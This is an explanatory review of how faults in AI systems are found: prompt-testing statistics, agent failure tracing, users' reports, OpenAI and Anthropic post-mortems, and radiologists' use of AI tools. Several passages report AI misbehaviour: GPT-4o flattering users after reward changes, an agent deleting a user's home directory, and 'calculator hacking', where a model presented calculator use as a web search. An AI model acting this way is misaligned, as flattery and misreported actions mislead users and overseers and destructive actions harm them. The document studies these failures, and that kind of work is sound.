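One correct answer after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the faulty version was also right 98 percent of the time. If 149 runs in a row are correct, the fault rate is probably below 2 percent, but it could still be 1 percent. The developer would need roughly 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the fault rate from 2 to 1 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level.

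Teams often use far fewer. One of the five practitioners interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* described three developers spending an hour or two entering a total of about 100 queries. If the results looked good, they settled on that prompt. A fault with a 2 percent chance of appearing in each query would not appear at all in about 13 percent of such sessions.

Repeating one question finds only the faults that appear at random for that question. The assistant might be wrong every time somebody asks about part-time contracts. If 2 percent of employees' questions are about those contracts, asking about the baker's leave 149 times will not reveal the problem. The developer needs 149 different questions, drawn at random from the ones employees ask.

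Chance also affects overall scores. One participant told Lyu and colleagues that the same model and software could get different scores on two runs, so it was impossible to know whether a failure was random or came from a design flaw. By chance alone, two runs of a system with a 70 percent chance of passing each of 100 tasks will differ by five points or more about half the time. More runs would help, but the participant said that running such a test after every code change would be prohibitively expensive.

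### Repairing a prompt

When a team finds a failure, it usually tries changing the prompt first, since editing a sentence takes seconds and needs no training data. "If we could fix it with prompting, we did," one of the five practitioners said. The same person had spent two months doing nothing but adjusting prompts. Accuracy went up, but eventually the team "just had to settle".

*Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024), which drew on interviews with 20 developers, treated work on prompts as a kind of programming. A follow-up by Liang, Yang and colleagues, *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025), listed 50 things that developers need to know when they change a prompt. They interviewed 16 developers, watched eight at work, surveyed 50, and then examined 72 tools. Sixteen of the needs, including four of the most important, were not met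 by any of the tools. Even where tools existed, most developers found the information by hand.

Developers can't step through a prompt line by line. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) describes indirect methods instead, such as removing or altering one part of the prompt and seeing what changes. Suppose the assistant's prompt contains a dozen rules, and the assistant gives the wrong answer about leave in 20 of 100 runs. A developer removes the rule that limits answers to 30 words, and the errors fall to two in 100, a drop too large to attribute to chance. A plausible explanation is that the limit led the model to leave out the exceptions.

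Deleting the rule may cause other problems, such as answers too long to read on a phone at the bakery counter. *Promptware Engineering* warns that a fix can introduce new faults, so the developer should rerun the old tests as well as the one that failed. Many teams have no organized set of tests. The five practitioners often kept theirs as informal lists in shared documents. They relied on gut feeling for most changes, and one said a full human review was only possible about once a month.

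Lee and Kahng's *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* presents a tool that turns each failure into a test. A language model generates difficult questions, and the developer marks any bad answer and writes down why it is bad. The tool then generates three similar questions to check whether the reason applies more widely, and suggests a new line for the prompt. It adds all the questions to the test set and runs the revised prompt on the whole set.

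To check the first step, Lee and Kahng wrote fixed rules representing four moderation policies. Under those rules, 3 percent of the inputs produced failures when they asked a model for typical user inputs, compared with 64 percent when they used their tool, which looks for difficult ones. The tool is therefore good for finding faults but, like any test set full of hard cases, poor for estimating how common they are.

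Sixteen people then tried the tool. Compared with a simpler version, it led them to write more detailed prompts, build larger test sets and get behaviour closer to what they intended. The study took place in a laboratory, so it can't show whether a product would fail less often after a year of use.

If developers add a rule to a prompt after every failure, the prompt can become as hard to change as the piles of filters that engineers described in older systems. A better model may not need those rules, and may even do worse because of them. One participant in the study by Lyu and colleagues said that workarounds for a weak model became "shackles" once the model improved. Developers can delete a rule more safely if they have saved the example that prompted it, because they can test whether the failure returns.

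### Finding a fault in a long chain of actions

Diagnosis is harder when the product is an agent, which takes a series of actions instead of giving one answer. If each step has a 2 percent chance of going wrong, about 18 percent of ten-step runs will contain an error, and so will 64 percent of 50-step runs. Many teams keep runs short. In the 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, 68 percent of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than five. Agents can now work alone for much longer, so these limits may have loosened since then.

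For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners at one multinational company about systems in which several agents work together. One participant said the agents would carry on to the end "even though nothing went right". Another sometimes waited ten minutes to check a single fix, because nobody could interrupt the process once it had started. A third could not tell how much each of three agents had contributed to a result, which makes it equally hard to tell which one caused an error.

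An agent's visible mistake can come long after its cause. Lyu and colleagues heard about an agent that started several thousand others. So much text built up that the new agents lost track of their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. A developer who looked only at the delete command would not learn why the agents ran it. The researchers recommend enforcing important limits outside the prompt, for example by blocking dangerous commands or requiring a person to approve them. Such limits would have protected the files even if nobody found the cause.

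*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), the most detailed field study, examines 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that Wu owns and runs. The system had about 40 scheduled jobs and 4,286 automated tests. In one incident, a web request failed and a logging bug saved the error page where the system normally kept its source material. A language model then used the page to write a report about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). There was no crisis, but the system delivered the report as routine industry news, and every test passed.

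An investigator tracing a case like this has to work backwards from the report to the stored text, then to the failed request. Wu's post-mortems separate the event that starts an incident, the design flaw that spreads it and the missing safeguard that hides it. Asking the model not to invent news would address only the last stage of this incident, while keeping error messages out of the source material would remove the false input.

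About 70 percent of the silent failures were discovered because a person read the system's output. Wu studied only incidents in which the automatic checks had shown nothing wrong, so this figure does not show how useful tests are in general. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the system's rule-based checks had prevented none of them, but that the checks added afterwards could stop 87 percent from happening again. A different operator might get different results, especially with more than one person reading the output.

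Researchers are trying to make this tracing more systematic. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) divides it into recording everything the agent observed and did, attributing the failure to a step or component, and turning the diagnosis into a repair. *AgentRx* (2026) looks for the step at which a run first became unrecoverable. This is more useful than finding the first error, since an agent may make a mistake at step 3, correct it at step 4 and make one it can't recover from at step 20.

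Developers should test a repair by rerunning the task from the step that failed, not from the start. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) found that failures in systems of several agents depended on what had happened earlier in the run, not just on the task, so a fresh run may succeed only because it never reaches the situation that caused the failure. It recommends keeping the history up to the faulty step, changing only what the repair is meant to change, and checking whether the original problem has gone. If an agent misread a delivery date at step 20, for example, the developer should restore the first 19 steps and rerun from there.

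The records can be too long for a person to read. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes evidence of faults scattered across millions of tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that models process. It uses another agent to read this evidence and report the causes of the faults, and it keeps the original records so that later steps can check the reports against them.

Such checks are necessary. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which the best model located the problems in only 11 percent of 148 records that experts had annotated. It also cites a 2026 study in which the best automated judge reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 against human labels of agent failures. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

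κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If chance would produce 30 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.76 means the judge and the people agreed on about 83 percent of cases. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them can't show how much models improved in between. A developer relying on a judge at that level would still look in the wrong place fairly often.

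### Are vibe checks a stopgap?

Nahar and colleagues treat manual testing as a burden that teams are trying to reduce, which suggests that vibe checks will matter less as metrics improve. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal judgement may remain necessary because providers build general models while each product has particular needs, people can reasonably disagree about what makes a good answer, familiar metrics often don't show what to change, and new evaluation tools take too long to learn.

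The last two reasons could disappear with better tools. Disagreement about what makes a good answer is more lasting, because a new metric will not make people agree on what is funny or patronising. Even in programming, where a team can run the code to see whether it works, 18 of the 20 people Lyu and colleagues interviewed in 2026 lacked a trustworthy signal of quality. One said that exceptional developers stood out largely for their "taste", which nobody knew how to measure.

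Some evidence also supports the view that informal checks are a stopgap. Teams in the same interviews were defining their evaluations earlier and using them to guide development, and several participants in the 2025 study were already turning their vibe checks into written criteria. Both studies took place only a few years into a new technology, so their participants' reliance on informal checks is weak evidence of what people will need in ten years.

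Practitioners will probably keep using vibe checks to discover new kinds of failure. No one had written a test for invented news about a platform crisis, but a reader could still see that something was wrong. Vibe checks are much worse for measuring how often a known failure occurs or for choosing between two similar prompts, since nobody can tell a 2 percent error rate from a 1 percent one by feel. The results also depend on who does the checking. The developers of the patronising chatbot had tried it themselves and thought its tone was fine.

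The supermarket could ask a few shop and personnel staff to read 50 random answers a week, and turn each new kind of failure into a test. If they went a year without finding a failure the tests had missed, the chain would have good reason to think that, for this assistant at least, staff had needed to read answers only until the tests were good enough.

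## How do users' reports reveal faults that a developer's tests missed?

Users see far more of a model's outputs than its developers do. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 100,000. A developer who tests 10,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. If users then hold ten million conversations a day, about 100 of them will contain the advice. Most people who receive it won't complain, and some won't realise that it is wrong, but if one in 50 reports it, the developer will receive about two reports a day.

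Users also know things that developers don't. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) cites a team that spent many months reducing gender and racial biases in image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Testing more photographs would have helped only if somebody had thought to include those buildings.

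Some failures become visible only with long use. Small-business owners on Yelp, a review site, said that good reviews of their firms disappeared after they declined to buy advertising. A tester who looked at each page once could not have noticed this.

Shen and colleagues call it "everyday algorithm auditing" when people detect and investigate harmful behaviour in a system they ordinarily use. They collected 15 cases from news reports and social media, and examined four closely. In the best-known case, from September 2020, a Twitter user posted a picture of a video call with a darker-skinned colleague. Twitter's cropping model, which was designed to pick the part of a picture that people would look at, showed only the lighter-skinned user. The user swapped the two sides of the picture and got the same result.

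Thousands of people joined in. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the model showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that his red tie was the reason, but swapping the ties didn't change either result. Twitter said it had tested the model for bias before using it, but then promised to rely less on the model and give users more control over cropping.

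These users tested rival explanations, which few of the developers in the room-model study did. But the users' results were not a fair sample. If the model had chosen between the two faces at random, McConnell would have appeared in all four thumbnails one time in 16. Thousands of people were trying photographs, so many would get a striking result by chance, and they would be more likely to share it than a dull one. Twitter could have settled the question by running the model on a few thousand randomly chosen pairs of faces.

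The attention a complaint receives is also a poor guide to whether it is right. Business owners' suspicions about Yelp led to many lawsuits, all unsuccessful, and a court dismissed the case for lack of scientific evidence. On the travel site Booking.com, guests who gave the lowest mark for every part of their stay found that the site still scored the hotel 2.5 out of ten. Any guest could check this, but it got little publicity. The site later lowered its minimum score to 1. Shen and colleagues searched for publicised cases, so the 15 they found can't show how often users' suspicions are correct.

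### Turning complaints into evidence

Many complaints are too vague to investigate. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum about its programming agent, one customer says that Codex keeps hanging and asks whether there is an outage. Another writes only "Me too", and a third objects to the rules about what the models may do.

More specific questions produce more useful answers. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) asked people to describe in a sentence how or why a model had failed on a particular input. They recommend asking "how" when an output, such as an image caption, can be wrong in many ways, and "why" when the error is obvious.

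Researchers trained a model to detect whether a person in a photograph was wearing glasses. The model was more than 99 percent accurate. They paid online workers to explain its mistakes. Ten AI practitioners, eight of them doctoral students, then searched the 163 explanations for patterns, using a tool that placed phrases with similar meanings close together. Seven of the ten suspected that thin, clear or missing rims caused mistakes, five suspected dark lenses, and four suspected something covering the eyes.

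Failure reports alone can't confirm such a pattern because they describe only failures. Suppose 40 of 100 reports mention clear frames. If 40 percent of people with glasses wear clear frames, the model does no worse on clear frames than on others. If only 5 percent do, clear frames appear in the reports eight times as often as expected. People can also give the wrong reason for a failure. The model might have missed a pair of clear glasses because the person wore them low on the nose. The tool therefore let practitioners try the model on new photographs or on edited ones, for example with the frames darkened.

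The researchers retrained the model with 673 extra photographs, many of which matched the most common suspicions, and compared it with a model given 644 ordinary extra ones. The targeted photographs produced better results at almost every training-set size, although both kinds helped less as the set grew.

However, the researchers already had the correct labels and showed the paid workers only photographs that the model had got wrong. The study is good evidence that ordinary people can describe a failure helpfully, but not that they would notice one.

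### Why companies set reports aside

In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies. All had asked users to help find harmful outputs, through interviews, focus groups, paid online tasks or reporting features in a product. Eleven then worked with the researchers on designs for better reports.

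Some of these efforts changed products. One team was building a model to predict who might donate to an institution. After talking to donors from minority backgrounds, the team realised that its database was full of rich white people, and it rethought what the model should predict. Another team paid workers to flag offensive sentences and found many that its model had missed. Five practitioners quoted users to persuade colleagues that a problem was worth fixing.

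But all 12 practitioners said they needed clear numbers to get their findings accepted. When developers asked one of them what percentage of users thought the recommendations were bad, the practitioner could offer only "a complex story". A product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive".

A team can miss a problem by looking only at the percentage of people who report it. Suppose 40 people check a sentence that is an insult in a dialect only two of them know, and only those two object. They are 5 percent of the group, but no one else could recognize the insult. Teams usually combine paid workers' answers by majority vote, which would discard the two objections. But a team can't act on every lone objection, and one practitioner wondered how to pick out the valuable ones among thousands of reports. Here, the team could ask the two people why they objected, then show the sentence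 to 20 more speakers of the dialect.

Eight of the 12 practitioners said companies gave some users priority over others. One explained that if a large group from a major research institute and a single user from a community college raised the same concern, the business team would have to put the institute first. "It's all about [the] yelling power," the practitioner said. Six raised concerns about bad publicity. At one company, users had looked for the worst outputs they could find and posted them on social media instead of reporting them.

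Privacy and legal rules also made it hard for all 12 to get information about users' backgrounds, which they needed in order to tell whose experience a report reflected. One wanted to test language software with marginalised communities, but data scientists would not approve a study without large-scale evidence. No such evidence existed because the company had never treated these people as users.

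The participants all worked in the United States, mostly at large companies, and cared enough about harmful outputs to have started this work. Other companies may well do less with users' reports.

### How OpenAI released a flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI described the incident in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

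OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses, scoring those with several reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has a weight of 1 − w, the total scores are

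honest: 0.8 − 0.3w
flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w.

The honest answer scores higher as long as w is below one third. At w = 0.4, it scores 0.68 and the flattering answer scores 0.72, so training would favour flattery even though the main signal still gives the honest answer a higher score.

OpenAI's usual checks gave no clear warning. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new model with those of people using the old one. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems.

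Experienced OpenAI staff also do vibe checks on each new model. Some were concerned about this model's tone and style, and some said it felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and released the model because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

The A/B test was probably weaker evidence than it looked. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to get good ratings by flattering users would tend to do well on such a test.

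The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from users' feedback and internal measurements that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its rules for approving releases. Problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a release even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. The company also began adding sycophancy tests to its approval process, planned early trials with volunteers for some releases, and promised to announce even subtle updates. It did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so outsiders can't judge how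 many good releases the new rule might delay.

A test for sycophancy will not detect a different fault, such as a verbal tic. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few strange metaphors asked colleagues to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent. The increase did not seem alarming until users and staff noticed a bigger one with GPT-5.4.

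Engineers found the cause by comparing groups of ChatGPT's responses. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. The engineers then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to be higher for outputs that mentioned the creatures. The mentions had also spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so Codex needed an instruction to suppress the goblins.

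### When the tested model is not the one users get

A model can pass every test and still perform badly for users because of a bug in the surrounding system. In August 2025, people began complaining about Claude, a family of models made by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, the cause was three bugs in the systems that run the models.

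One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. From 5 August it affected 0.8 percent of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. People who reached the wrong server were likely to be sent back to it, so some got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

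Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The last bug made a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens sometimes return completely wrong ones. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

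A bug that affects 0.8 percent of requests is hard to see in an average because it can lower the overall score by at most 0.8 percentage points. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which made the bugs harder to detect. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations and had not immediately connected a surge of complaints on 29 August with the change to its servers. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

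Specific complaints help most in finding faults that tests missed. Suppose a company usually receives about 1,000 complaints a day, give or take 100. Fifty more about "worse answers" would not stand out, but 50 about Thai characters in English text would, because the usual number is close to zero. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters and said it would continuously run quality evaluations on the systems that serve users.

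Seven months later, Anthropic published a similar account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, after users complained about its programming agent. This time the causes were three changes to the product. One, on 4 March 2026, reduced the default amount of reasoning the agent did before answering. Anthropic already knew from its tests that this made the agent slightly less capable but much faster. Users disagreed with the choice, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.

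The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the program deleted it on every later turn as well, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

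The third change was an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail, and to write even less between actions. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop, so Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

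OpenAI had received similar complaints about Codex in autumn 2025, but neither its main product metrics nor its employees' own use immediately confirmed them. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team improved the command for sending feedback so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware it had run on. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

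OpenAI's team found several small causes but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. OpenAI also moved all its employees to the version that customers used. Anthropic decided on a milder form of this remedy in 2026, after its staff had missed a bug partly because they used a different version from customers.

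### What companies leave out

Companies choose which of their failures to write up, and their first accounts may be incomplete. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention its testers. Days later, it admitted in a longer explanation that it had released GPT-4o despite testers' doubts.

Anthropic's early statement, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted in *Anthropic status* on 9 September 2025, was also reassuring. The company attributed the trouble with Sonnet 4 to bugs affecting "a small percentage" of requests (Willison, 2025). It added in its post-mortem eight days later that about 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Both statements can be true, because someone who sends hundreds of messages has many chances to run into a rare bug.

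Investigators can also miss a cause. In January 2026, a Codex user reported a problem with a security measure that had been in the released program since 1 October, a month before OpenAI published the findings of its investigation. According to johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the report included the root cause, measurements and a way to reproduce the problem, and a fix followed the next day. The measure can't explain complaints from September, but it was already in use when OpenAI was investigating.

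Post-mortems also arrive late. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain the 2026 problems and argues that developers need information during an incident. The criticism of the delay is fair, although Anthropic had told users about the change to the default reasoning when it happened.

Companies' admissions against their own interest are fairly credible. OpenAI had little reason to falsely claim that it had overruled its testers. But companies rarely publish post-mortems about failures that their tests caught before release, so published cases make tests look less effective, and users' reports more important, than a complete record would.

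### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Companies can also use past conversations to look for failures before users encounter them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes one method. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes identifying information and replaces the old model's reply with one from the unreleased model. It then searches the new replies for misbehaviour and counts how often each kind occurs. After release, it repeats the counts on live conversations to check its predictions.

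The company tested this on about 1.3 million conversations with several GPT-5 models, all from users who had let it use their data to improve its models. It tracked 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, such as lying about using tools. It recorded its predictions for GPT-5.4 before that model's release, while those for the other models were retrospective.

OpenAI's predictions of how often a behaviour would occur were too high or too low by a median factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs ten times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size gives a prediction of 15 or about 6.7. The worst errors were roughly tenfold, so a behaviour predicted to occur ten times could occur once or 100 times. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that in 92 percent of cases the method correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common.

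When a behaviour's frequency changed substantially, the method predicted the new rate better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. It also made the models less likely to recognise that they were being tested, which matters because a model might behave well only when it detects a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones and nearly all examples in some traditional evaluations.

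The simulation would also have revealed "calculator hacking" before release. In this behaviour, a model used a browser tool as a calculator but presented the action as a web search. This result is encouraging, but calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, and one case is far too little evidence to estimate how many new failures the method would miss.

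Outsiders, who can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, can use public ones instead. When OpenAI tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. Smaller organisations can replay conversations too. The supermarket, for example, could replay 5,000 past questions before switching its staff assistant to a new rented model.

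The method could miss failures like those described above. OpenAI simulates only one reply at a time, so the method could miss a model that becomes more flattering over a long conversation. People may use a new model differently from the old one. A simulation before release can't detect a server problem that begins three weeks later, as one of Anthropic's did.

OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and some rare failures are severe. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2026), this most often happened when people gave Codex full access to their computers without its usual protections. The model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home directory by mistake. To find such failures before release,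 developers have to create the dangerous conditions on purpose, because a random sample of past conversations may not include them.

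## What do radiologists do when an AI tool disagrees with them?

Radiologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from medical images, often have only minutes to decide whether to act on an AI tool's output. They are responsible for the diagnosis either way.

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied how radiologists responded when AI tools disagreed with them in three departments of a large US teaching hospital. The departments used the tools to help detect lung cancer, detect breast cancer and estimate the maturity of children's bones. Over ten months beginning in January 2019, the researchers watched 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours, recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews.

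All three tools used neural networks, had done well in published tests and gave no reasons for their results. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result. In every department, the opinion and the result differed in most of the cases the researchers observed. Yet only the lung radiologists regularly used the tool's results in their final diagnoses.

### Lung cancer

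A radiologist looking for lung cancer examines a CT scan, a stack of X-ray images that show the body in slices. The radiologist first looks for nodules, small lumps that may be cancerous. Nodules look like small white circles, but so do hundreds of normal structures. The radiologists scrolled through slices 5 millimetres thick for an overview and then through 1-millimetre slices. A white circle that continued from slice to slice was probably a blood vessel, while one that ended abruptly was more likely to be a nodule.

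Ribs could hide part of the lung, so the radiologists often worried that they had missed something. They found it easier to judge whether a nodule was dangerous, because they had fairly clear criteria, such as its size and whether it had grown. One radiologist relaxed after finding that a 3-millimetre nodule had been the same size five years earlier.

The tool circled each place where it detected a nodule. It regularly left out nodules that the radiologist had found, and even more often circled places the radiologist had not picked out.

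A radiologist whom the researchers call Dr. T finished reading a scan, opened the tool's results and saw three circles he had not expected. He went back to the scan to examine each circled spot. Radiologists in this department typically did this by zooming in, scrolling through the neighbouring slices, changing the contrast to study the spot's shape and density, and finding the same place on older scans. Dr. T rejected one circle and added the nodules marked by the other two to his diagnosis.

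Lebovitz and colleagues use the term "AI interrogation practices" for the things experts do to relate a tool's claim to their own evidence. The name is slightly misleading, since the radiologists could not ask the tool anything. Instead, they re-examined the scan where the tool had drawn a circle. They could then accept the tool's claim, reject it or combine it with their own, as Dr. T did. Another radiologist, Dr. F, quickly recognised two unexpected circles as normal pieces of bone. Radiologists felt more confident after this kind of check, even when they overruled the tool.

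The radiologists also came to depend on the tool. When a technical fault stopped its results from loading, Dr. V messaged and then phoned a technician, and worked on another case while she waited. She then scrolled through the scan several more times before reluctantly writing her report without it.

### Breast cancer

On a typical day, each breast radiologist assessed more than 100 patients and spent less than three minutes on each. They searched mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) for faint white patches in tissue that could itself be white.

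The harder question for the radiologists was whether a patch was likely to be cancer. They studied its shape and edges, compared it with images from earlier years and considered the patient's history. Colleagues often disagreed. Dr. C found a small oval with sharp edges that had not changed for several years. These signs were reassuring, but she still called the patient back for more tests.

The tool put a star on a suspected mass, a triangle on suspicious calcifications (flecks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer) and a plus sign where it detected both. It occasionally left unmarked an area that worried the radiologist, but far more often it marked areas the radiologist considered normal. Dr. C could not see why it had marked some calcifications and not others that she thought looked identical.

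The radiologists usually glanced at an unexpected mark and dismissed it. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. They also didn't drop their concerns about areas the tool left unmarked. One radiologist recalled a patient because of such an area. A week later, Dr. L examined new images and judged the area benign, so relying on the tool might have spared the patient a second visit. But a radiologist who cancelled every recall of this kind would probably miss some cancers.

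### Bone age

Bone age measures how mature a child's skeleton is, and doctors use it when deciding whether to give growth hormone. To estimate it, a radiologist compares an X-ray of the child's hand with textbook pictures of typical hands at different ages. The radiologists considered this easy. *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, reports that one of them said anybody with a high-school education could do it.

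The tool entered a bone age in the draft report, in years and months, but marked nothing on the X-ray. Its figure roughly matched the radiologist's estimate in about a third of cases. Dr. D once judged a boy's bones to be eight or nine years old when the tool's figure was closer to ten. She checked the X-ray and the textbook again to find out why, saw nothing new and kept her own estimate. This was the usual outcome because she had only one image to re-examine.

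Radiologists changed the tool's bone-age estimate in more than 68 percent of cases, by one month to two and a half years. Many of these changes probably made no difference to the patient, because the radiology report mainly states whether a child's bone age is normal, and the normal range is wide. One radiologist changed the estimate from 17 years and 4 months to 19 years, but the patient counted as normal either way.

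The tool also influenced people who often disagreed with it. One radiologist had begun reporting ages in years and months "since the AI started doing it", although a colleague said her human brain didn't know what 10 years and 1 month looked like.

### Why did only the lung radiologists use the results?

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the radiologists' response depended on whether the tool reduced their uncertainty, how much time they had and how much they could check in their images. The lung radiologists were often unsure, and a CT scan gave them many ways to examine a spot the tool had circled. The bone-age radiologists had little doubt to begin with, and they had only a single flat image to examine.

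The breast radiologists were at least as uncertain as the lung radiologists, so the amount of uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. The type of uncertainty may matter more. The lung radiologists worried mainly that they had missed something, and a circle on a CT scan helps with that. The breast radiologists worried most about whether a patch they had already seen was cancer, and an unexplained triangle did little to settle that. They also had less time. If the tool added marks in 80 of a day's 100 cases, spending one more minute on each of those would add 80 minutes to the day.

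The study can't separate these explanations, because the departments differed in several ways at once. The tools may also have differed in quality. Lebovitz and colleagues treat them as similar, partly because all had good published results, but the breast radiologists complained that theirs marked a lot of normal tissue. If its extra marks were wrong more often than the lung tool's, both departments may have been responding sensibly to their tools.

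The size of the difference is also unclear. In the 2019 paper, which covered 34 radiologists and more than 500 diagnoses, Lebovitz described the lung and breast radiologists together, reporting that both groups paused over the tool's marks but rarely made meaningful changes to their diagnoses. In 2022, after observing about twice as many diagnoses, the researchers reported that lung radiologists regularly updated their opinions. The extra observations may have revealed a real difference, but neither paper gives the number of lung diagnoses that changed, so "regularly" could mean one scan in three or one in 30.

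### Does checking lead to better diagnoses?

The tool may have saved the patient's life if the two nodules that Dr. T added were cancer, or led to needless scans if they were harmless. Lebovitz and colleagues lacked the long-term results needed to find out, and they acknowledge that ignoring the breast tool may or may not have been better for patients. Their study is good evidence of when doctors engage with a tool, but it doesn't show that engagement made diagnoses more accurate. The lung radiologists' greater confidence doesn't show this either, because a confident diagnosis can still be wrong.

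Distrusting a tool can be reasonable even if the tool is good. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely with a tool that detects bleeding. About half trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

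Radiologists can be right to reject most of the flags they disagree with, even when most of the tool's flags are correct. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 head scans show bleeding. The tool flags 95 of these and 45 of the 900 scans without bleeding, so 68 percent of its flags are correct. A radiologist working alone finds 95 of the 100 bleeds and raises no false alarms. If the tool and the radiologist make mistakes independently, the radiologist will disagree with the 45 false flags and about five correct ones, for bleeds the radiologist missed, so only about one in ten of the disputed flags is correct.

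The radiologist is therefore right to doubt a disputed flag but should still look again, because dismissing all 50 flags would miss five bleeds the tool had caught. The breast radiologists' quick glance may have been a fair compromise if nearly all their tool's extra marks were wrong.

Studies that compare the radiologist's and the tool's opinions with a known answer give different results. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a tool on children with a brittle-bone disease. At least five radiologists contradicted the tool in 86 instances, and they were right in 76 of them. A radiologist who disagrees alone has much weaker grounds for overruling a tool.

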